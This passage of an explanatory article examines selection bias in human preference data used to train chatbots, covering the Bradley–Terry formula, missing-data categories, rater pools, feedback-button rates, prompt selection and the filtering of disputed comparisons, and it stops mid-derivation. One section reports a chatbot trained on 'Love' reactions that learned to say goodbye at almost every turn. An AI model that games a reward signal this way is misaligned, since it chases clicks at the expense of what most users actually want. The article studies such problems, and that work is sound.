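# Detecting Unknown Selection Bias in Human Preference Data for Model Training

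## Human preference data and the vocabulary of missing answers

Human preference data are records of which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged better. Companies that build chatbots use these records to train their models to give answers people like. The people who give the judgments are called raters, and they may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users. They are seldom a random sample of the people the chatbot will serve, and the questions in the data are seldom a random sample of the questions it will receive. Selection bias is the resulting gap between what the collected judgments show and what the judgments of the whole intended group would have shown. It is hardest to detect when a person's chance of giving a judgment depends on the judgment itself, because there is no record of what the people who gave no judgment thought. Survey statisticians have faced the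 same problem for decades in polls that many people decline to answer, and most of the tools for handling it come from them.

### From a vote to a trained model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, and then train it further on example answers that people wrote. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain why another stage follows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. It is hard to write down the one correct answer when the goal is tone or harmlessness, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one.

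The developer collects comparisons. In each comparison, one person sees a prompt (a user's question or instruction) with two answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces allow a tie or ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, though developers often reduce the response to a plain A or B before training. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the method, that the winning answer need not be correct, only preferred to the other.

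From the votes the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. Nobody observes these scores directly, so the fit needs a rule that links scores to votes. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

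The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. For a single pair of answers on which 58% of voters chose A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Votes can only determine the differences between scores, because adding 5 to every score would leave every probability unchanged.

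In practice, the reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. It can therefore score answers that nobody has voted on, so a modest number of votes determines the scores of many more answers.

In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to maximize its answers' scores minus a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The penalty is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Because the scores are imperfect, training without the penalty can push the chatbot towards repetitive or long-winded answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the votes, but it relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula.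 With either method, a skew in who votes can affect the score differences and, through them, the chatbot.

### Human votes in 2026

Developers now use other signals alongside human votes. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code, so no one needs to vote. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even then, someone has to decide what to reward besides correctness, such as style or length. For open-ended tasks, developers may ask another language model to pick the better answer in the rater's place, or to mark each answer against a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where automatic checking is impossible. Researchers have also combined the two, using rubrics to generate artificial preference data and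 preference data to train models that write rubrics.

The question of whose preferences count remains even with an AI judge. Liu and colleagues treat the judge's choices as a stand-in for the choices humans would have made, which leaves open how well the two match.

Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but company documents confirm that some of it comes from people. Anthropic states in the system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the training material and adds that chats may be used for training if users give them thumbs feedback. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*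 mentions information from users and human trainers, alongside synthetic data.

### Ten thousand votes out of a million

Suppose a company wants to know which of two versions of its chatbot people prefer. It shows users 1,000,000 pairs of answers, with answer A always from one version and answer B from the other. Voting is optional. The company receives 10,000 votes, of which 5,800 favour A.

A response rate of 1% is about what real products get. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, clicked a thumbs button on roughly 0.6% of turns. *UXBench* (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants, or 0.16%. Both figures are for buttons under a single answer. A side-by-side choice that interrupts the user may well attract more clicks, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

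If the 10,000 votes were a random draw from the million comparisons, the company could be confident in its 58%. The usual 95% margin of error would run from about 57% to 59%. But that margin covers only the luck of a random draw. Write q for the share of the 990,000 silent cases in which the person would have chosen A. The share for the whole million is then

0.01 × 0.58 + 0.99 × q.

The votes determine the first term, 0.0058, but give no information about q, which carries 99% of the weight. If q is also 58%, most people prefer version A. If q is 45%, the overall share is about 45%, and the company has picked the wrong version based on 10,000 votes. Any value for q therefore depends on an assumption about why people didn't vote.

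Users who don't vote may not resemble those who do. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which studies learning from ordinary conversations, classed only 1.25% of user messages as positive feedback, explaining that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Dissatisfied users mostly do not click either. In the same 40,000 sessions that yielded 65 dislikes, *UXBench* flagged 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. Some of those repeats surely had other causes, but even if many did, the dislike button captured only a small fraction of the dissatisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs feedback from users of Claude, cautions that the people who click are self-selected and may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. This over-representation is plausible but was not measured.

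### Whose preferences the votes should represent

So far the example has treated the million comparisons as the population of interest, but other choices are possible. The target population is the set of people and prompts whose preferences the training is meant to reflect, and the preference share is the fraction of that population that prefers A to B. Liu and colleagues regard deciding what to estimate, before fitting a richer model, as the central statistical challenge when raters disagree.

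The choice between weighting comparisons equally and weighting users equally can change the winner even when every comparison receives a vote. Suppose half of the million votes came from 10,000 heavy users with 50 comparisons each, and half from 100,000 light users with 5 each. Heavy users prefer A 64% of the time and light users 40% of the time. A wins with 52% if each comparison has equal weight, but loses with 42% if each user does. Both figures are correct. A company that cares about the typical exchange on its service would want the first, and one that cares about the typical customer would want the second.

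A developer might also target everyone its chatbot's answers affect, including people who never use it, such as patients whose doctor consults it. A government might care about all adults in its country. Many of those adults have never typed a prompt, so someone has to decide which prompts they should judge. Someone also has to decide how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. An average lets a large group outvote a small one on every question, so a developer might prefer a separate estimate for each group or some compromise between them.

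Bias is the difference between what a method yields on average and the true value for the target, so it is undefined without a target. If the figures for heavy and light users were the true ones behind the 5,800 votes, the 58% from those same votes would be 6 points too high as an estimate for comparisons and 16 points too high as an estimate for persons.

### Response propensity and Rubin's three cases

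Each person's judgment on each comparison in the target has a response propensity, which is the probability that it enters the data. In the example, the propensity averages 1%. It is zero for an adult who does not use the chatbot, and collecting more votes from users will not change that. Bias depends on whether the propensity varies and what it varies with.

Statisticians sort missing data into three cases, a scheme that grew out of a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. The chatbot examples below apply the scheme to invented numbers, and each produces exactly the 10,000 votes and 5,800 wins for A of the running example. The target in every example is the full million comparisons.

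Judgments are *missing completely at random* when the propensity is unrelated to the judgment and to everything else about the person or the prompt. Suppose all users voted on every comparison, and a server fault then deleted 99 of every 100 votes at random. The remaining votes would be a random sample, so the 58% would be accurate to within the one-point margin.

Judgments are *missing at random* when the propensity does not depend on the judgment once recorded characteristics are held fixed. The propensity may still depend on those characteristics, so despite the name, the votes can be far from a random sample. Suppose 200,000 of the comparisons involve computer code and 800,000 do not. Users vote on 3% of the code comparisons, which gives 6,000 votes, and on 0.5% of the rest, which gives 4,000. Within each kind of prompt, people who prefer A are as likely to vote as people who prefer B.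 A receives 70% of the votes on code and 40% elsewhere, for a total of 5,800 votes out of 10,000, or 58%. But code makes up only a fifth of the target, so the true share who prefer A is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, which makes A less popular than B.

The company can find this out because it knows the prompt for every comparison, whether or not anyone voted on it. It can then weight each kind of prompt by its share of all comparisons. An auxiliary variable is a characteristic known for both the respondents and the target population, and correcting the bias depends on having the right one.

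Judgments are *missing not at random* when the propensity depends on the judgment itself, even with the recorded characteristics held fixed. Suppose answer B is usually short and complete. Users who prefer it copy what they need and leave, while those who prefer the longer answer A are still reading when they notice the voting buttons. Suppose also that the million split evenly, with 500,000 preferring each answer, and that the split is the same for every kind of prompt. If people who prefer A vote 1.16% of the time and people who prefer B vote 0.84% of the time, the company again receives 5,800 votes for A and 4,200 for B. A difference of about a third of a percentage point in propensity gives A 58% of the votes when its true share is 50%, and weighting each kind of prompt by its proper proportion would not correct the error. Selection that remains after adjustment for everything on record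 is called hidden selection.

Let R be 1 if the judgment enters the data and 0 if it does not, let Y be the judgment, and let X be the recorded characteristics. In the first case, P(R = 1 | X, Y) is constant. In the second, it varies only with X. In the third, it varies with Y even when X is held fixed.

Whether votes are missing at random or missing not at random depends on what the company has recorded as much as on how its users behave. If the logs in the code example didn't show which prompts involved code, the 460,000 people who prefer A would still have voted at a rate of 1.26% and the 540,000 who prefer B at a rate of 0.78%, but the company would have no data to explain the gap. The missing votes would then be missing not at random. Conversely, a team that logs the right characteristic can sometimes turn data that are missing not at random into data that are missing at random.

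### Absent votes and faulty votes

Everything above concerns votes that nobody cast or that never reached the data, but recorded votes can also be wrong. A tired rater may click the left-hand answer to finish the task, or a rater with no opinion may pick one because the form requires a choice. Researchers have given these measurement errors a good deal of attention in 2026.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain or distress may drift towards answers that offer immediate comfort. They describe how to test this hypothesis but have not yet measured an effect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran an experiment with 50 raters that secretly presented people with the answer they had rejected as though they had chosen it. The raters did not notice in 91% of 200 such trials, which casts doubt on how firmly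 they had held their preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded ratings express no real preference. They found that removing the most inconsistent raters from one data set flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Selection and measurement error need different remedies because fixing one leaves the other in place. If all one million users in the example had voted, there would be no selection, but every measurement error would remain. Even if the 10,000 actual voters had settled preferences and reported them perfectly, the preferences of the other 990,000 users would still be missing. Asking the same voters the same question again can expose careless or unstable answers, but it doesn't add answers from anyone who didn't vote.

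Random recording errors and selection can also shift a result in different directions. If one vote in ten were recorded the wrong way round, regardless of which answer the voter preferred, a true 60% among the voters would appear as 58%, because random errors pull a share towards one half. Selection can move the share either way.

People without a preference fall between the two. When such a person skips the vote, there is no hidden judgment to recover, so an analyst has to choose a convention, perhaps counting them as half a vote for each side or leaving them out of the target. The running example avoids this problem because all one million people lean towards A or B. All 10,000 recorded votes are also correct, so any error in the 58% beyond chance comes from who voted.

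## Who supplies the feedback

A paid rater's judgments reach a developer only if the rater signs up with a labelling platform, passes the developer's tests and keeps working. A volunteer has to hear of a public comparison site and care enough to vote. A chatbot user has to notice the feedback button and bother to press it. People drop out at each step, and if those who prefer answer B drop out more often than those who prefer answer A, the recorded votes are biased towards A.

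Small differences at successive stages multiply. Suppose the target population splits evenly between A and B, and people who prefer A are 20% more likely to sign up. Among those who sign up, people who prefer A are 10% more likely to pass the test, and among those who pass, they are 5% more likely to stay. Overall, they are about 1.39 times as likely to end up in the data (1.2 × 1.1 × 1.05). This multiple is the response ratio, k, which is the response rate of people who prefer A divided by that of people who prefer B. A k of 1.39 turns an even split into 58% for A, the figure in the running example. The percentages are invented, but a developer could easily miss a difference of any of these sizes.

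### Paid raters

Pay attracts people to labelling platforms, most strongly where local wages are low. Many people in these places read English as a second language, and they may like plainly worded answers more than the chatbot's other users do. This is a conjecture, as are the other links between traits and preferences below, unless a study is named.

Qualification tests can select on preference more directly. OpenAI hired labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, through Upwork and Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI measured how well their rankings matched those of its own researchers. It also checked whether they flagged the same texts as sensitive. Such a test helps screen out careless candidates, but a careful candidate who likes blunt answers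 will also do badly if the researchers like tactful ones. The agreement score cannot distinguish between the two, and rejecting both makes the pool more like the researchers.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the public documentation for six model families, reports that Anthropic selected its most prolific early crowdworkers instead of filtering them by agreement. This selects for people who keep doing the work, perhaps because they read fast or tolerate repetition well. Fast workers may favour answers that are easy to judge at a glance, such as short or neatly formatted ones.

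Instructions can weaken the link between who raters are and how they vote. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that project managers and clients, rather than the raters, often decide which values the labels should express. If raters follow such instructions closely, who they are matters less, but their votes also reveal less about their own preferences.

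### The make-up of known rater pools

Most of the detailed figures on rater pools date from 2020 to 2023 and describe people whose votes trained models that companies have long since replaced. The figures for OpenAI come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and the InstructGPT paper, and those for Anthropic come from Chalkidis. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes the raters for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes the volunteers who wrote and rated an open dataset.

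| Pool | Reported make-up |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, summarization, 2020 | 45% American, 30% Filipino |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT, 2022 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American |
| Anthropic, 2022 | All in the United States; 68% White; about 80% aged 45 or younger |
| DeepMind, Sparrow, 2022 | All UK residents with English as first language; 81% White; 54% female |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 89.1% male; median age 26 |

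The pools differ so much that nobody could guess the make-up of one from another. They can also be very small. Chalkidis says InstructGPT had about 40 labellers, three quarters of them under 35. A margin of error based on the number of votes doesn't account for all the votes coming from a few dozen people.

A rater pool with an unusual make-up, such as one that is 81% White, still gives the right preference share if White raters and other raters prefer the same answers. The demographic figures also have a selection problem. OpenAI's 2020 survey of its labellers was optional. The OpenAssistant team announced its survey in a channel on the chat service Discord and received 270 replies, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* cautions that active contributors were probably more likely to answer. Contributors who had already left the channel had little chance of being counted.

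Chalkidis, whose audit runs to August 2025, found that most of the information on how companies choose and prepare raters comes from the early papers. OpenAI's reports from GPT-4 onwards added nothing on hiring. Google said it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but did not make clear whether these include preference data. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside data work platforms engage and manage its workers. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents quoted in the previous section also name the channels through which judgments arrive. The channel shows which of the steps above apply, but not who supplied the judgments. The early figures are a poor guide to the people behind current models.

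### Volunteers on a public comparison site

A public comparison site shows visitors two unlabelled answers and invites them to vote. People visit such sites because they are interested in AI, and these enthusiasts may want more technical detail, or have less patience with refusals, than the average chatbot user.

The French government runs a site of this kind, compar:IA, to gather preference data in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, from a site with over 300,000 unique visitors. Visitors need no account and receive no payment, ranking or badge. The team sees the lack of rewards as a sign that the votes reflect spontaneous interest, and nobody has a financial reason to click through quickly. But the team acknowledges that the site tends to attract people already interested in AI or digital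 tools, and that outreach through schools and other institutions reinforces this.

The size of that lean is unknown because compar:IA collects no demographic information, a deliberate choice meant to protect privacy and make it easy to take part. As a result, nobody can weight the votes to match the French population, since there are no voters' ages, for example, to compare with official statistics. Termignon and colleagues note that it is also impossible to tell whether one group of users is responsible for a model's high or low position.

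This may soon matter more because the team expects over 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026 through PIX, a national programme for digital skills. That is about five times the number of visitors the site had received by February. If many of the students vote and a model then climbs the ranking, no one could tell from the site's records whether the model or the mix of voters had changed. The team may add optional questions about users' backgrounds, which would help, though only willing users would answer them.

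### HUMAINE and the limits of quotas

Researchers can also recruit people to fill quotas. For a project called HUMAINE, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They used Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online research. The quotas covered 22 groups, or strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in Britain. Each stratum contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

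Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side for at least three turns. They then picked the better model or declared a tie, once overall and once for each of four narrower qualities, such as communication style. An AI monitor warned people who made little effort and removed them after three warnings, which happened to fewer than 1.6% of participants.

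Petrova and colleagues analysed the votes with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows for ties. It gives each model a general score and adjusts that score for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. To rank the models for the population, they used post-stratification, which means averaging the adjustments with each group weighted by its share in census data.

Age made the largest difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did best with older participants. The oldest group also declared more ties than the youngest (12.5% against 9.7%).

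Chance accounts for some of this movement. Many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores, so a few votes could reorder them. But chance would also move ranks in the ethnic and political groups, whose samples were similar in size, so it is unlikely to explain why the figure for age is about twice as high. A pool with a median age of 26, like OpenAssistant's, could therefore rank models quite differently from how the adult population would, even if every rater were careful.

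Quotas and census weights deal with that skew, but they do not remove self-selection into the platform, because they fix how many people over 55 take part but not which ones. As a made-up example, suppose a fifth of people over 55 are at ease with computers and prefer answer A 70% of the time, while the rest prefer it 40% of the time. The true share for the age group is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. If four fifths of the over-55s on a research platform are at ease with computers, the platform's figure is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. Giving the age group its exact census weight does not change the 64%. HUMAINE's real error could be far smaller, but its size cannot be estimated from its data.

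Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. The company has a commercial interest in the view that recruited panels are better than self-selected volunteers, and the three criticize the rival public voting site Chatbot Arena for relying on self-selected users. Their list of limitations includes the restriction to two countries and the lack of quotas for gender, education and social class, but not possible bias in who signs up to Prolific. Participants could also return for further rounds, so people who liked the work could cast more of the votes.

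### Users who press a feedback button

Only people who still use a chatbot can rate its new versions. *Reading Between the Lines* compared the tone of Google developers' messages to Cider Chat over four weeks with whether they used it again in the next four. Developers whose messages were more negative were somewhat less likely to return. The correlation was only 0.15, and people stop using a tool for many reasons, but the direction is what we would expect if disappointed users leave and stop giving feedback.

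Published feedback rates range from 0.1% to about 75%, largely because they count different things. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to an answer. In Cider Chat, 0.6% of turns were rated, and 2% of conversations contained a rated turn. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) studied BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in 2022. In that study, 19% of conversations included at least one thumbs up or down, and 31% of users gave at least one. Of 526 people surveyed in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 went on to say how often they used such buttons, which suggests that about three quarters had used them at some point. These figures are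 compatible because a person who clicks once in a year counts as someone who gives feedback, even though nearly all of that person's judgments go unrecorded.

Familiarity with software is one trait that could affect both whether users click a feedback button and which answers they prefer. Of 78 people in the same survey who explained why they had never given feedback, 27 had not known that they could. Users who overlook the button may also be more likely to want answers that explain more.

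Many users who never click still express an opinion in words. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback in users' messages in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public dataset and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. In Cider Chat, an AI classifier labeled about 7% of turns negative in tone and about 1% positive. Written feedback is also subject to selection, because satisfied users often leave without commenting.

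BlenderBot 3 offers the most informative comparison between messages that received user feedback and messages that did not. Xu and colleagues asked paid crowdworkers to judge samples of both. The crowdworkers rated 82.5% of the messages without feedback as good, compared with 89.7% of those with a thumbs up and 38.4% of those that users had marked as off topic. Applying these rates to the full message counts, we can roughly estimate that users gave a thumbs down to about 6% of the messages that crowdworkers would have called bad, and a thumbs up to about 2% of those that crowdworkers would have called good. The chance that a user recorded a judgment therefore seems to have depended on the judgment itself, which would make the data missing not at random. This estimate uses the crowdworkers' judgments as a proxy for the users' own.

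Feedback also varied with the kind of user. Xu and colleagues separated out the conversations in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages, many of which involved people trying to provoke the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 22.8% of the chatbot's messages bad in these conversations, compared with 14.5% in the others. But the users in the flagged conversations gave fewer thumbs down, as well as fewer thumbs up. A developer who took fewer thumbs down to mean more satisfied users would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot did better in these conversations.

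Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues guarded against this sort of error in *Working with AI* (2025). They drew two samples of about 100,000 Bing Copilot conversations each, one from all conversations and one from those with a thumbs reaction. They used the second only for its ratings, because of possible "strong selection bias". They had a language model estimate how often Copilot completed the user's task in the general sample. Across types of work, these completion rates correlated above 0.75 with the share of positive reactions. The reactions are therefore a fair guide to which tasks go better than others, but the share of positive reactions could still be too high or too low for any given task. If dissatisfied users were always twice as likely to click as satisfied ones, every share would be too low, but their order would not change.

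All these comparisons are between messages, conversations or tasks, so they don't show whether people who click differ in age, occupation or taste from people who never do.

### What happens when developers train on the clicks

Meta's experiment shows how a reward model can learn users' clicking habits along with their preferences. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a Love reaction, and counted every answer without one as a negative example. Such a model learns the share of users who like an answer multiplied by the share of those users who click Love. Suppose 80% of users like a factual answer and one in 1,000 of them clicks Love, while 40% like a warm farewell and four in 1,000 of them click Love. The farewell gets twice as many Love reactions (0.16% against 0.08%) even though half as many users like it.

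In a chatbot study by Han and colleagues, Love reactions clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them at the end of a chat. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. When the researchers gave the Love score a large weight in training, the share of the chatbot's answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. The reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with actual Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. But the test counted the same kind of click that the reward model predicted, so it could not show whether the majority of users, who left no reaction, were any happier.

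Side-by-side votes avoid the problem of treating silence as dislike, but users have little reason to cast them carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a remedy for the occasional two-answer screens in ChatGPT. The company would take the two answers from different models, one of them known to be stronger. If careful users choose the stronger model with probability μ, a given user chooses it with probability

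1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully careful. The company estimates η from each user's past votes and discards the votes of users who score low.

The form of the method that Cai and Li mainly analyse assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a careful user who likes the weaker model's style looks the same as someone clicking at random. Suppose all users are careful, and half choose the stronger model 70% of the time while the other half choose it 40% of the time. The true preference share is 55%, but the measured share is 70% after the filter has removed the second half. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their prompts differ, which could help if the groups also captured differences in taste, but the company would still need a value of μ for each group. Cai and Li propose estimating it from a few dozen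 comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, so the filter would favour users who agree with the company's own judges, much as OpenAI's ranking test did in 2022.

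## Which prompts and comparisons get labelled

Even a representative group of raters will produce skewed data if they judge an unrepresentative set of questions. A question can drop out before it reaches the training set because the user keeps it private, a filter deletes it, a selection program skips it, or the people who clean the data discard it after the vote. The damage depends on whether a type of question becomes rarer, disappears, or is kept or discarded based on the votes it received.

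### From a question to a stored comparison

Visitors to compar:IA, the French government's comparison site, agree before they start that others may reuse what they type. Termignon and colleagues say that people are therefore often reluctant to enter work-related, confidential or regulated queries, and that the data include little on law, healthcare, internal administration and corporate decisions. Natural science and education together make up 32% of the site's topic labels, compared with 3.5% for law and 3.2% for health. Some visitors may also type short, simple prompts to test the models rather than to complete a real task.

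A site's design also affects what people ask. *Search Arena* (2025) describes a tab added to the public voting site Chatbot Arena (now Arena) for models that can search the web. The tab's interface encouraged questions suited to a search engine. About 24,000 conversations produced 12,000 votes.

The compar:IA team uses a language model to look for personal data and excludes any conversation that contains it, along with the conversation's votes, from the public release. This removes about 5% of conversations. A question about a blood test or a dispute with a landlord is more likely to include personal details than one about photosynthesis, so the filter probably makes topics that users already hold back even rarer in the data.

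Researchers also remove duplicates. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) keeps one comparison per question identifier from an early Chatbot Arena release, which leaves 32,980 comparisons. A stricter filter that merged identical questions would give a question the same weight whether one person or a thousand people asked it. This weighting suits a developer who cares about distinct questions, but not one who cares about typical use.

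Nvidia has documented its selection steps unusually well for its HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert calls the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users volunteer their conversations. They removed non-English prompts and prompts containing code, because their raters weren't qualified to judge them. They then used a program to sort the rest into about 1,000 topics, sampled equally from each, and gave the most complex prompts twice the weight of those at other levels. Raters had instructions to skip anything containing personal information.

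Some developers use an algorithm to pick the comparisons expected to be most informative. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) tested this on Arena votes between five models. After 300 rounds, adaptive selection did about as well as random selection, and neither method predicted preferences much better than guessing. Selecting uncertain cases can change the mix of prompts even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

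Whoever collects the votes also chooses which two answers to compare. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew each pair from two of 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Arena picks models at random, but with unequal probabilities. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes a finding by Singh and colleagues that companies' closed models appear more often than open ones. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds and the choice of models does not depend on the prompt, this unequal sampling only makes some models' scores more precise than others. But no one can vote for a style of answer that none of the models produces. Lambert notes that developers prefer to collect votes on answers from the model they are training or closely related models, because different models have different patterns.

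### When coding prompts are over-represented

Suppose a developer pays for 10,000 judgments on whether a short or a long answer is better. Coding prompts make up 80% of the labelled comparisons but only 30% of what people ask the chatbot. Raters prefer the short answer 70% of the time for coding and 40% of the time for everything else. The labelled data then give the short answer a share of

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%,

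while its share in actual use is

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%.

The short answer wins comfortably in the data and narrowly loses in use, although every rater voted honestly and nobody declined to vote.

The developer can correct this by weighting each group's votes by its share of use divided by its share of the labels. Each coding vote then counts as 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 of a vote, and each other vote as 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 votes. The 5,600 coding votes for the short answer count as 2,100, and the 800 other votes for it count as 2,800. The short answer therefore gets 4,900 of the 10,000 weighted votes, or 49%.

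The correction increases the margin of error from about 0.9 points to 1.5, because most of the weight now rests on the 2,000 judgments outside coding. The developer would learn that the two answers are roughly level, but could not be confident that the long one leads. The correction also depends on the labelled coding prompts resembling the coding prompts in actual use. If the developer had favoured complex prompts, as Nvidia did, weighting by topic alone would not correct that skew.

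A reward model takes the prompt as input as well as the answers, so it could learn to favour short answers for code and long ones elsewhere. The mix of prompts would then matter much less. It matters most when what the model learns from one type of prompt also affects its scores on another. In the extreme case, the model can learn only one length preference for all prompts. The best fit to the unweighted votes then gives short answers an advantage of ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58, on every prompt. With the right mix, the advantage would be about −0.04, which is close to indifference. Training the chatbot on scores from the unweighted fit would push it towards short answers even in the 70% of use where most people prefer long ones.

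Real reward models fall somewhere between these extremes, and published comparisons do not show where. The datasets differ in content. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorted the claims that users make in three of them and found that factual claims dominate Anthropic's HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment has relatively more claims about morals and relationships. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models performed worse on datasets they had not been trained on. But the datasets differed in the source of the answers and the labelling rules as well as in content, so the paper does not attribute the drop to any one of these differences.

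### Prompts with no chance of a label

Weighting fails when a type of prompt has no labels, because there are no votes to weight. If the developer in the example had labelled only coding prompts, it would have found a 70% preference for short answers and could not have known from its data that the figure for other prompts was 40%. *HelpSteer2* had a gap of this kind by design, since the team tried to remove all code and all languages other than English. Someone who uses it to train a chatbot for programmers has to assume that preferences in ordinary English conversation also apply to code.

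Nvidia filled the gap by collecting new labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 8,857 comparisons on code and 8,063 in languages other than English. The raters for code needed work experience in software engineering, and those for other languages had to be fluent. The same team deliberately filtered out tasks with harmful or illegal content, so the dataset offers little evidence about which reply to a dangerous request people would prefer, and a developer would need separate data for that.

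Gaps are harder to notice inside a category that looks well supplied. The compar:IA data contain 28,624 topic labels for law and justice. A company that builds a chatbot for law firms might give these prompts more weight until law reached its target share. But if lawyers kept their confidential contracts off the site, the extra weight would go to legal questions that people were willing to make public, such as a student's question about the constitution. The topic totals would then match the target even though the contracts were missing. Termignon and colleagues suggest separate sites for professional use, with a controlled group of participants and stricter limits on access to the data.

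### Dropping the comparisons that raters dispute

Developers often ask several people to judge the same comparison, and those people often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets for comparisons in which raters picked different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in *HelpSteer2*. Ghafouri and colleagues describe filtering out such comparisons, or giving them less weight, as current practice.

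Keeping only unanimous comparisons can reverse which answer raters appear to prefer. In a hypothetical example, three raters judge each of ten comparisons between a blunt answer A and a tactful answer B. Seven comparisons end 2–1 for A, one ends 3–0 for A, and two end 3–0 for B. A gets 17 of the 30 votes (57%) and wins eight of the ten comparisons. But only three comparisons are unanimous, and B wins two of them. If all ten prompts were about the same topic, weighting by topic would not restore A's lead, because the developer dropped comparisons based on how people voted.

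Several filtering rules, each milder than requiring unanimity, can together have the same effect. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five raters scored each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues removed a comparison if any rater thought that neither answer was valid. They kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the comparison if these differed by more than 2 points. They then averaged the three scores, rounded to a whole number, and excluded ties (comparisons that came out at zero) from reward-model training.

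Together, these rules mean that a comparison reaches the reward model only if the three remaining raters all picked the same winner. Scores on opposite sides of zero can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. If two raters mildly prefer one answer and the third mildly prefers the other, their scores average a third of a point from zero. This rounds to zero, so the comparison counts as a tie and is left out.

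Unanimity also exaggerates how strongly people feel as a group. Suppose three raters judge every comparison independently, and each prefers A with probability p. Among the unanimous comparisons, A's share is

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

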